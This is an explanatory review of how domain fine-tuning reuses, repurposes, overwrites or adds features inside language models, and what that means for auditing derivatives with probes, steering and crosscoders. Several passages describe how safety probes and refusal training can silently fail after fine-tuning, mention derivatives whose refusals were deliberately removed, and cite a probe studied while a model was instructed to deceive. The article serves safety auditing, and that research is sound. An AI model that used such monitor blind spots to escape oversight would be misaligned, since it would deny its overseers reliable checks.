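# What domain fine-tuning does to a language model's internal features, and what this means for safety audits

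## Features, fine-tuning and the possible outcomes

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already had a first, general round of training. Companies and research groups make and release many specialised language models this way, training a general model further on medical text, program code, mathematics or examples of a preferred way of answering. The model before fine-tuning is the *base model*, whether it is a raw text predictor or already a chat assistant, and the model after fine-tuning is its *derivative*. The two usually share an architecture and most of what their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) encode. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, investigate how the derivative's internals differ from the base model's and whether safety checks on the base model still hold for the derivative.

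### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the state of the computation at each token is a list of numbers called the *activation*. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, might be given the prompt "She is on warfarin. Can she take ibuprofen?", which a pharmacist would recognise as a question about bleeding risk. The activation at the final question mark after layer 10 is a list of 4,096 numbers.

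Layers add to the activation and do not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the activation after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

Here h_0 encodes the token itself. Attn_k is the output of layer k's attention module, which moves information between tokens, and MLP_k is the output of its MLP block, which transforms information at each token separately. The running total is the *residual stream*. Information about warfarin that layer 6 added is still in the sum at layer 10 unless a layer in between cancelled it. For the same reason, a change to one early layer alters the input of every layer above it.

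A *feature* is a property of the input or of the coming output that the model represents. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the concept and causally affect what the model does. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. The model would then represent "dangerous drug combination" by moving the activation along that feature's direction, and the distance moved would be the feature's strength. A single direction may be only part of how the model represents a concept. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that switches refusals on and off need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

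A *linear probe* tests whether a property can be detected in a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect a few thousand prompts, half of them about dangerous combinations, record the activation h for each, and fit a weight vector w so that the score w·h is high for the dangerous half and low for the rest. The probe may succeed merely by detecting a word such as "warfarin". *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task that gives words random labels. If a probe does nearly as well on those labels, its accuracy is weak evidence about the concept.

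Unlike probes, which find only what somebody thought to label, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the arrows d come from a large learned dictionary and almost all of the amounts f are zero. For the warfarin prompt, the few non-zero entries might be "blood thinners", "over-the-counter painkillers" and "question on someone else's behalf", though people have to infer these names from the texts that activate each entry. A dictionary entry is called a *latent*, and it need not match a real feature of the model. The sum is also only approximate. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a normalised squared error of 0.21 for a public SAE with 16,384 latents applied to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which means the sum missed roughly a fifth of the signal.

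In *steering*, the experimenter adds a multiple of some vector v to the activation while the model runs and watches the output. Often v is a difference of means, the average activation over prompts with the property minus the average over all prompts. If adding v to a question about vitamin C makes the model warn of bleeding, the direction helps cause such warnings. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports an example in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Suppressing one feature led the model to attempt song lyrics it would normally have withheld on copyright grounds, and amplifying the feature made it refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

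### Kinds of further training

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that the term "fine-tuning" covers quite different ways of deriving one model from another, and that a published derivative may result from several undocumented steps. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined public derivatives of small open models, including code models, cybersecurity models and models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals.

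*Continued pretraining* keeps the original objective of predicting the next token but changes the text, for instance to medical journals. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, and the model learns to predict the answers. *Distillation*, in the form most relevant here, is supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. DeepSeek made its small reasoning models this way, by training existing open models on reasoning written by its large model R1.

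*Preference training* uses judgements about which answers are better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single answers marked desirable or undesirable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard algorithm, often uses scores from a second model trained on human preferences. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each answer's score with the average score for a group of answers to the same prompt. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can provide the scores.

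A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) restricts how the weights can change and works with any of these objectives. The trainer freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A low-rank correction can still change behaviour substantially, so the small number of trained parameters is a poor guide to safety.

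### Reuse, repurposing, overwriting and new features

Any of these procedures can affect features in four ways, each with its own pattern of measurable signs. In *reuse*, a feature keeps its direction, the inputs that trigger it and its effect, though it may become stronger or weaker. In *repurposing*, the feature persists but fires on different inputs or drives different outputs. In *overwriting*, the feature's information can no longer be recovered from the derivative's activations. The derivative may also gain a *new feature* for a property that the base model did not represent.

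| Outcome | Direction | Strength | Triggering inputs | Effect on output | Newly trained probe succeeds in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | same | same, higher or lower | same | same | both models |
| Repurposing | same or similar | any | changed, or | changed | both models |
| Overwriting | nothing left to compare | zero | none | none | base model only |
| New feature | no counterpart in base | up from zero | new | new | derivative only |

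Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a case of repurposing in which the difference appears in the effect column. They studied backtracking, where a reasoning model breaks off with a "Wait" and tries another approach, in a derivative of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They fed reasoning texts to the base model, took its layer-10 activations from shortly before each backtrack, and computed a difference-of-means vector. Adding this vector to the derivative made it backtrack more. The base model did not backtrack more when they added either this vector or the corresponding one from the derivative. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. So the direction was largely present before the reasoning training, and the training gave it an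 effect on backtracking. The experiment covers one model and uses counts of words such as "wait" and "hmm" as a stand-in for backtracking, and Ward and colleagues call it an existence proof.

A model can stop doing something long before it loses the information behind it, so it is easy to conclude too early that fine-tuning has overwritten a feature. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text with some of the grammar's rules deleted. The models soon almost stopped producing text that used the deleted rules. But replacing a surviving rule in the input with an equivalent deleted one barely changed the models' internal state, and they could still use the deleted rule to predict what came next. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

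### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has just two numbers and the base model has four features, at most one of them active at a time. Each moves the activation 2 units from the origin along its own arrow: "drug interaction" to the right, "dosage" up, "reported error" to the left and "harmful request" down. Neutral text stays at (0, 0). An auditor builds one probe per arrow on the base model, and each probe fires when the activation extends more than 0.8 along its arrow. A hospital then fine-tunes the model, with these results:

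| Feature | What happened | Base activation | Derivative activation | Score on the base model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | tripled | (2, 0) | (6, 0) | 2 → 6 |
| Dosage | rotated by 30° | (0, 2) | (1, 1.73) | 2 → 1.73 |
| Reported error, on error reports | unchanged | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 2 → 2 |
| Reported error, on insurance claims | fires on new inputs | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | 0 → 2 |
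| Harmful request | disappeared | (0, −2) | (0, 0) | 2 → 0 |

The fine-tuned model simply reuses the feature whose activation tripled, and the probe for it still works, but the alarm threshold is now too low. A passing mention of two drugs that raised the activation by 0.4 in the base model raises it by 1.2 in the fine-tuned model and triggers the alarm.

The rotation lowers the dosage probe's score by only 13%, since cos 30° is 0.87. But every dosage text now extends 1 unit along the drug-interaction arrow, past the threshold of 0.8, so the drug-interaction probe gives a false positive each time. Whether the derivative also confuses the two depends on whether its later layers have adjusted to the rotation. Whether this counts as reuse depends on the cutoff one chooses. The cosine of 0.74 in the backtracking experiment is strong evidence that the two directions are related, even though it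 corresponds to an angle of 42 degrees, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

The error feature has been repurposed, and the auditor will miss this if they only rerun the old tests. All the numbers on error reports are identical before and after fine-tuning, so the change is visible only on the insurance claims.

No probe of any kind can now distinguish harmful requests from neutral text at this layer, which is what overwriting means. If the derivative had put harmful requests at (0, −0.2) instead, the old probe would also have missed them, but a new probe with a lower threshold would have found them. An auditor therefore has to train a new probe, and try other layers, before concluding that the information is gone.

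Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, use two statistics to compare a feature's strength and direction across the two models. They calculate both from paired arrows in a crosscoder, an SAE variant that learns one dictionary for both models. The first, ρ, is the derivative's share of the combined length of the two arrows, and the second, θ, is the angle between them. For the arrows above, the tripled feature has ρ = 6/(2 + 6) = 0.75 and θ = 0°, and the rotated one has ρ = 0.5 and θ = 30°. The repurposed error feature has ρ = 0.5 and θ = 0°, the same values as an unchanged feature. Classification also depends on the cut-offs. In the paper's Llama-3.2-3B comparisons, a feature counted as exclusive to the derivative above ρ = 0.5 for five training methods and above 0.78 for the sixth, so five of the six rules would have classified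 the tripled feature as new.

### Present, readable, used

It takes separate evidence to show that a feature is present in a model, that a given tool can read it, and that the model uses it. The harmful request at (0, −0.2) was present, but the old probe could not read it. Steering with the backtracking direction reliably changed the derivative's behavior, so the model uses it, but the direction made a poor probe. Ward and colleagues found it active throughout the text, including in places with no backtracking nearby.

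The opposite error, taking an accurate probe as proof that the model uses the information it detects, is more common. Tiwari and colleagues examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model answered "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. They ranked the SAE's latents by alignment with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents. Removing latents high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, against 6% for latents high only on the probe list and 1% for random ones. The gap shrank to 12% against 8.5% when they chose the latents on one half of the data and tested on the other, so the ordering is better established than the size of the gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in Qwen3 14B, where one can often decode a word's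 broader category from directions that have little influence on the model's word predictions.

The size of a change also doesn't show whether the model uses what changed. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the layers whose activations changed most during fine-tuning were largely unrelated to the layers that drove task performance.

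### What a derivative inherits

A base model often comes with a safety record: evaluation results, probes that monitor it for deception or misuse, and training to refuse harmful requests. It is unsafe to assume that a fine-tuned derivative will behave as this record suggests, although developers often assume that the whole record carries over. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely degraded safety, and *Lost in Refusal* (2026) cites others in which the change in safety differed between languages. The fine-tuning domain also doesn't predict whether a model will become safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested medical fine-tunes and found that UltraMedical had become safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had become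 less safe.

Behavioural results like these do not show what changed inside the model, and the remedy depends on that. If the fine-tuned model reuses the base model's features, the old probes may need only new thresholds or a correction for rotation, though the extent of rotation has to be measured. Repurposing is harder to detect, because a monitor can pass every test on the original inputs while the feature it tracks has acquired new triggers or new effects. If fine-tuning has overwritten the features the model used to recognise harmful requests, steering along the old direction cannot restore that recognition, and the model has to be trained again to recognise them. If those features remain but no longer lead to refusal, a light repair may be enough. Probes built on the base model will miss a new feature unless it happens to overlap with a direction they already track. Evaluations may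 miss it too because, as Anthropic observes, people write them and can cover only the risks they have thought of.

*Model diffing* is the study of a model through its differences from a reference model. The term comes from the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018, and *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) gives an early public account of it.

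## Theory and small controlled models

Fine-tuning adjusts weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In a network with more than one layer, even one with only two weights, this procedure changes strong features faster than weak ones. We should therefore expect fine-tuning to reuse or repurpose existing features by default, and to create new ones only under particular conditions.

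### Why existing features have a head start

Take a network that multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that y = a·b·x. The weight a sets how strongly the network detects a feature, and the readout weight b sets how strongly that feature affects the output. Let the correct answer be s·x and the error ½(s − ab)², for inputs whose average square is 1. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

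da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight. If both are zero, neither changes, however large the error. If they start equal and small, their product u = ab follows du/dt = 2u(s − u), so u grows almost exponentially at first and levels off near s. For s = 1, the output barely changes for about the first 2.3 units of time, as u grows from 0.0001 to 0.01. It then takes about another 2.3 to reach 0.5 and another 2.3 to reach 0.99.

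Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived equations for how linear networks learn. The output of these networks is always a weighted sum of their inputs. The time to learn a relationship in the data is roughly proportional to 1/s, where s is the relationship's strength, so the network learns the strongest relationships first. A nonlinear network followed similar curves on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task. The staged learning comes from having two layers. According to *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019), a linear model with a single layer learns all the relationships at the same time.

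Now suppose the network already detects the feature but doesn't use it, with a = 1 and b = 0. The readout weight b then grows without an initial slow phase. Similarly, before the reasoning training, the backtracking direction was present in Llama-3.1-8B's activations but had no effect on backtracking. Training keeps a² − b² constant, so the two-weight network ends at a ≈ 1.27 and b ≈ 0.79, with a new readout and a detector 27% stronger than before.

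A weight of exactly zero is a special case, but very small weights delay a feature's growth relatively little. Starting from a product of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁴ makes the feature a hundred million times weaker but only triples the time it takes to reach 0.5. In a network with many features, competition matters more. If existing features remove most of the error early on, little remains to drive the growth of a new one.

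### How fine-tuning distorts features

The same arithmetic explains an early warning that fine-tuning the whole network can give worse answers on inputs missing from the training data than training only the readout. Suppose the network also has a second input z, which it detects with a starting weight of 1, and the correct answer is x + z. Both inputs share the readout b, which starts at 0. If z is zero in all the training examples, its detector weight never changes, while a and b move to 1.27 and 0.79 as before. The network then answers correctly for x but gives 0.79z for z, which is 21% too low. Training only the readout, with both detectors frozen, would have brought b to 1 and made both answers correct.

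Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning a two-layer linear network changes its features for inputs in the space spanned by the training examples, but not for inputs in perpendicular directions. The readout is fitted to the changed features, so it is wrong for the unchanged ones. Stopping early does not help, because the error persists throughout training.

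They tested the idea on image classifiers. In one test, the training images were satellite photographs of North America and the test images showed Africa and Europe. Averaged over ten such shifts, training all the weights gave 59% accuracy on the unfamiliar images, against 66% for training only the output layer. On familiar images, training all the weights did better, with 85% against 83%. Training the output layer first and then all the weights gave the best averages on both, with 69% on unfamiliar images and 86% on familiar ones. The internal measurements agreed only weakly with the theory. On a dataset of 17 animal categories, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images about 13% further than those of unfamiliar ones.

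The proof depends on an output layer that starts out badly aligned with the task, such as that of a new classifier. Language models normally keep their pretrained output layer during fine-tuning, so this cause of distortion should be weaker in them.

### Features absent at the start of post-training

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, apply the zero-stays-zero result to a model that goes through general pretraining, post-training on a specialised domain, and fine-tuning by a downstream user. They analyse a two-layer linear network and assume that all three tasks use the same set of directions. They take this framework from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which argues that longer pretraining makes a model's weights more fragile under later updates.

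Under this assumption, each feature reduces to a single strength, like the product ab. Some features need the same strength in every task. Feng and colleagues use "inconsistent" for general features that need to be stronger for the domain than for pretraining or the downstream task. Specialised features matter only for the domain, and inputs from pretraining and the downstream task never activate them.

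After purely general pretraining, the specialised features are at zero and post-training cannot grow them. Post-training instead reduces the error by strengthening the inconsistent features, and downstream fine-tuning then undoes that change. Mixing domain data into pretraining makes the specialised features nonzero, so post-training can strengthen them. Downstream fine-tuning then does not change them because its inputs do not activate them.

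As an example, take one general feature that needs a strength of 1 for the domain and 0.2 otherwise, and one specialised feature that needs a strength of 3:

| Model and stage | General feature | Specialised feature | Squared error on the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early exposure, after post-training | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| No early exposure, after downstream fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0 | 9.64 |
| Early exposure, after post-training | 0 | 3 | 1 |
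| Early exposure, after downstream fine-tuning | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The general feature is at 0 in the early-exposure model because the proof stops pretraining once the model has learned a fixed number of features, and the specialised feature takes the general one's place. The proof also sets unlearned features to exactly zero, although pretraining in the same model leaves them tiny but nonzero. Two of its other assumptions contradict each other. The first is that specialised features are stronger than inconsistent ones in the pretraining mixture. The second is that specialised features are less than half as strong as the shift an inconsistent feature must undergo in post-training, which would make them weaker than inconsistent features in any mixture. The conclusion holds without the second assumption if post-training fits the domain accurately enough, and the example above omits that assumption.

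Feng and colleagues pretrained language models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on web text. In one set of runs, they post-trained the smaller model on MusicPile, a corpus of music-related text, until its loss stopped improving, and then fine-tuned it on the chemistry corpus ChemPile. Including MusicPile in pretraining barely changed the music loss immediately after post-training, but models pretrained on more of it had forgotten less after the chemistry training. When the total amount of music text was fixed, using all of it in post-training gave the best immediate result, and moving some of it into pretraining gave better retention.

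The billion-parameter models mostly followed the same pattern, but early exposure did not noticeably improve the trade-off between remembering the old task and learning the new one when the models were post-trained on FLAN, an instruction dataset. It did help with a more modern instruction mixture. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned a public 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, on chemistry. The model forgot examples already familiar to its base model about a quarter as much as unfamiliar examples that had the same loss before the chemistry training. That comparison is correlational. All the experiments measured loss on text, so although the results fit the proposed mechanism, they do not show that the models contain specialised features.

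In longer training runs, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 200 billion tokens reaches a lower test loss after fine-tuning if a few per cent of the pretraining text comes from the target domain. The improvement is 2.0% for MusicPile, 1.5% for ProofPile, a collection of formal mathematical proofs, and 0.8% for ChemPile. The model also forgets less general knowledge. But models with this early exposure overfit less during fine-tuning, so the gap between their performance on the training text and on new text is smaller. Reduced overfitting could explain the lower test loss whether or not pretraining created specialised features. With only 3 million tokens of domain text, long pretraining repeats the same passages so often that the final model can end up worse than one without early exposure.

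### Four regimes of reuse and refinement

Besides the data, the size of the weights before pretraining affects what fine-tuning does with features. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed diagonal linear networks. Every input in these networks has its own detector and readout weights, so the network in effect adds up the outputs of many copies of y = a·b·x. After pretraining, the detectors keep their values and the experimenter resets the readouts to a chosen size.

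This model has too little fine-tuning data to determine a unique set of weights. Many sets fit the data perfectly, and the starting weights determine which one gradient descent reaches. Anguita and colleagues express this effect of the starting weights as a penalty on each feature and distinguish four regimes. The penalty favours solutions with few active features in the "rich" regimes and small changes to many features in the "lazy" ones.

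| Regime | Starting weights | What fine-tuning does |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, pretraining-dependent | small overall, detectors larger than readouts | reuses strong pretrained features with little refinement |
| Rich, pretraining-dependent | small overall, intermediate balance | reuses pretrained features and refines the selection |
| Rich, pretraining-independent | detectors much smaller than readouts, readouts then reset near zero | learns a few features with no preference for pretrained ones |
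| Lazy, pretraining-independent | large overall, or readouts reset to a large size | spreads changes over many features, whatever pretraining learned |

In the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime, the penalty is the square of a feature's new strength, divided by its pretrained strength. Giving a feature a strength of 1 gives a penalty of 1/3 if its pretrained strength was 3, and 10 if it was 0.1. The network can still use a weak feature, but only if fitting the data requires it. Anguita and colleagues also prove that no starting weights combine the strongest preference for pretrained features with the strongest preference for using few features. The intermediate regime, which is rich and pretraining-dependent, works well when the new task needs only some of the features learned in pretraining.

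The two-weight network shows why the balance between layers matters. A large pretrained detector lets its new readout grow immediately. If both start small, each detector-readout pair has to grow together, and the pairs with the strongest support in the data grow fastest.

To test the theory outside linear networks, Anguita and colleagues pretrained an image classifier on 98 categories and fine-tuned it on two others, with fifty random splits. Starting with smaller weights in the earlier layers improved the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new images. After fine-tuning, the model's representation used fewer dimensions, and these largely overlapped with those it had used before, as the theory predicts for the rich, pretraining-dependent regime. The ordering of individual weight scales was not always consistent, and the experiment did not control how many features the two tasks shared. The theory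 also does not identify which regime applies to a released language model, which has many nonlinear layers and usually keeps its readouts.

### Adding a feature without disturbing the old ones

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) proves that fine-tuning can add a feature while leaving the existing ones almost untouched. In the paper's nonlinear network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The correct answer is the sum of the outputs of m + 1 such units. When fine-tuning starts, m hidden units already match their targets, and one spare unit has a tiny weight vector pointing in a random direction.

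The training method changes the output weights much faster than the hidden weights. In the proof, it refits the output weights completely each time the hidden weights move. The tiny spare unit therefore receives a large output weight, which makes the gradient on its hidden weights large. Its direction turns at a rate inversely proportional to its squared length, so a unit 100 times shorter turns 10,000 times faster. In the limit, the spare unit turns to match the missing feature while all the others stay fixed. A tiny weight changed slowly in y = a·b·x because the weight multiplying it was also tiny, whereas here the large output weight lets the tiny unit turn quickly.

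The number of training examples needed grows with the number of inputs d but not with m. Learning all the features from scratch would need a number of examples at least proportional to m·d. The guarantee assumes that the features are perpendicular, the inputs are Gaussian noise, and d is at least of the order of m², so that the spare unit is likely to start in a suitable direction.

Boursier and Flammarion relaxed the first condition in a simulation with 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples. The two-timescale method reached a low test error with almost no distortion of the old features, though it needed many more passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning distorted them substantially. Training the output layer first, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, also distorted them substantially, because the output weights still had to readjust once the new feature emerged. Ordinary fine-tuning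 uses the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every layer, so the proof shows only what fine-tuning can do under favourable conditions.

### Wrappers over surviving capabilities

Experiments on small transformers, the architecture of today's language models, show more directly what ordinary fine-tuning does. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained models to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar. In one version, almost all the pretraining examples asked for the number of a's. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The model did well on such strings and poorly on others, as it would if it counted the a's and added one.

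Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper* around a capability that survives underneath. In the terms used here, the wrapper repurposes the count of a's, which still exists but now drives a different answer. They supported this reading in several ways:

- **Pruning.** They searched for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of a's. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and damaged the new one. Deleting neurons is unlikely to build a counter from nothing, so the old one had probably survived. But the search selected neurons for exactly this effect, so it does not show that fine-tuning had changed only those neurons.
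- **Probing.** Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations, with accuracy rising through the layers much as in the pretrained model. Accuracy fell only when the researchers used the higher of two learning rates and pretraining had included very few examples of counting b's.
- **Retraining.** They trained the model to count a's again. It recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had covered b's well, and in about 3,000 steps if it had not. A comparison model that had learned to count only b's needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate. The advantage in the harder case was therefore modest.

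A test with short children's stories gave a similar result. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned story-writing models to stop producing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In the two runs where fine-tuning had reduced twists to 12% of stories, 30 steps of retraining raised the share to 56% and 44%. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining went from 12% to 31% in the same number of steps. The difference had disappeared after 3,000 steps. In the other four runs, 31% to 69% of stories still had twists before the retraining began, so their quick recovery is weaker evidence.

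Surviving capabilities do not last indefinitely. In experiments with deleted grammar rules, Luo and colleagues found that the model stops using a rule in a time inversely proportional to the learning rate, but loses its representation of the rule in a time inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. A tenfold lower learning rate thus means ten times as many steps to suppress the behaviour and a hundred times as many to erase the representation. They attribute the slow loss of the representation to random noise that builds up in the weights. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, speeds up this loss, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delays or prevents it. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed the same gap between losing a behaviour and losing its representation.

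### Predictions for large transformers

The claim that absent features stay absent is the least likely to hold for a large language model, because it requires a linear network and weights of exactly zero. Developers also usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. A weight with a small but consistent gradient then moves about as fast as one with a large gradient, which removes much of the slow start in y = a·b·x. These objections don't rule out a weaker prediction, that fine-tuning uses existing features first because they can reduce the error immediately, and adds features where the existing ones leave errors that further training can remove. If so, a short fine-tune in a familiar domain should mostly reuse and repurpose features, and new features should be more common after long training on text unlike anything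 in pretraining. Studies of the features inside real specialist models can test this.

Feature distortion should be greatest on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data. An auditor who tests a base model's probes on a version fine-tuned for medicine should use both medical and general text, because probes that look reliable on general text could still fail on medical text. The size of the effect in language models is hard to predict because the clearest evidence comes from image classifiers with new output layers.

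The evidence that suppressed capabilities survive is stronger, since it comes from transformers trained on natural text as well as artificial tasks. The models were small and the capabilities simple, but if a derivative no longer shows a dangerous capability after brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate, auditors can reasonably start by assuming that the capability is probably still there and that further training may bring it back quickly. Erasure is more plausible after long training at a high learning rate, both for dangerous capabilities and for the features behind safe behaviour.

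## Specialist models taken apart component by component

If fine-tuning mostly reuses or repurposes features, as theory and small models suggest, the same parts of the network should do the specialist work before and after it. Researchers can test this by tracing which parts of a base model and its fine-tuned version produce the answers. Keng and Sun (2026) did this for a medical model in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*. Largely the same parts handled medical terms in both models, although the medical model was no better with the terms than its base model and in one respect worse.

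### A medical model and its base

Keng and Sun compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general chat model, with UltraMedical, a medical model derived from it. They built two tests from terms in electronic health records. In the understanding test, the model sees a term in context and chooses its definition from five similar ones. In the identification test, it decides whether the term is medical jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. Half of the terms count as jargon.

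| Test | Questions | Chance | Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 1,495 | 20% | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Identification | 2,990 | 50% | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The gap in understanding may be noise, because the confidence intervals overlap and the gap shrank to 0.3 points when Keng and Sun dropped the instruction to act as a clinical assistant. The gap in identification remained under every rewording they tried.

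When identifying jargon, UltraMedical and its base model disagreed on 565 terms, 563 of which UltraMedical labeled as jargon. It was wrong on 367 of those, including "elevated" and "vaccination", and right on 196, including "dressings" in a note about surgery. UltraMedical thus behaves much like its base model with a lower threshold for jargon. These counts exclude roughly 1,030 terms that both models got wrong.

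Some of the 367 errors may not be errors. Every term in the test, including those labelled non-jargon, comes from a list of terms that medical experts considered hard for readers with at most a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun reclassified a term as non-jargon if an automatic comparison found its medical definition close to an everyday one in Wiktionary. The threshold is lower whether or not these labels are right, but how much this reduces accuracy depends on them.

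### Splitting an answer into contributions

To find the source of the shift, Keng and Sun used a method that Ting-Yun Chang and colleagues published in 2024. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*. In a multiple-choice test, only the logits of the option letters matter. Because the residual stream is the sum of what the layers add to it, each logit is also a sum of contributions from the layers.

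The terms of that sum come from individual components. An attention module consists of several *attention heads* that work in parallel, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads and one MLP block in each of its 32 layers, or 1,056 components in all. The formula is

logits = Σ w_j (U_Y · C_j), summed over components j = 1 to 1,056.

C_j is the output of component j after the model's final normalisation step, which rescales activations. U_Y is the part of the output matrix that turns activations into logits for the option letters. The weight w_j is 1 in the unmodified model.

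Suppose three components contribute 2, 0.5 and −1 to a model's score for "jargon" over "not jargon". The total is 1.5, so the model answers "jargon". If the term is actually an ordinary word, only the third component would have given the right answer on its own. Lowering the first component's weight from 1 to 0 would change the total to −0.5 and correct the answer. At full scale, Keng and Sun measured how often each component would be right on its own, and then trained the weights.

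### The same components in a different balance

In the understanding test, the same four components ranked highest in both models: head 24 in layer 17, head 3 in layer 26, head 1 in layer 31 and the MLP block in layer 29. Each on its own was right 70% to 76% of the time. To compare the full rankings, Keng and Sun used a version of Kendall's τ that gives most weight to the top ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They found 0.72 for understanding and 0.59 for identification.

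A component can score well without the model depending on it, so Keng and Sun also removed components by setting their outputs to zero. Removing the 20 components that scored highest for understanding reduced both models' performance to chance, while removing random ones did much less damage. It made little difference whether they chose the components from the model's own ranking or from the other model's. Head 24 in layer 17 was especially important, and removing it alone lowered Instruct's score by 6.5 points and UltraMedical's by 7.3.

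The evidence is weaker for identification. The two models' five top-scoring components do not overlap, but the scores are so close that chance could easily reorder them. Removing the top components did about as little damage as removing random ones. The best evidence for shared components therefore comes from the test on which the two models are almost equally accurate.

Reweighting the models' components provides further evidence about the jargon threshold. Keng and Sun froze both models and trained only the 1,056 component weights, using 1,200 identification questions. UltraMedical's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, closing about half the gap to Instruct's original accuracy, mainly because it made fewer false positives. Instruct's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.8%. In UltraMedical, the weights of the layer-29 MLP block and head 27 in layer 30 fell to nearly zero, while in Instruct they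 stayed between 0.27 and 0.39. After reweighting, UltraMedical stopped classifying "addiction" and "tablet" as jargon in two of the notes.

Both components are among the best at choosing definitions. Keng and Sun conclude that medical training amplified their existing tendency to favour "jargon" and did not reorganise the model's knowledge. Training would then have reused existing components at a higher strength, as with the tripled drug-interaction feature that set off false alarms at its old threshold. They infer the amplification from how far training reduced the weights, a less direct method than comparing the size of each component's output in the two models.

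Some components that help identify medical jargon also help with jargon from another field. Keng and Sun gave Instruct a similar identification test with terms from materials science, plus a general reading test with yes-or-no questions as a control. Nine components ranked among the top 50 for both kinds of jargon but not for the reading test, compared with about two expected if the rankings were unrelated. One of the nine, head 10 in layer 20, was right on 77% of the materials science terms, compared with 74% for the whole model, but on only 56% of the medical terms. Since Instruct is the general model, medical fine-tuning cannot have created these components' sensitivity to jargon.

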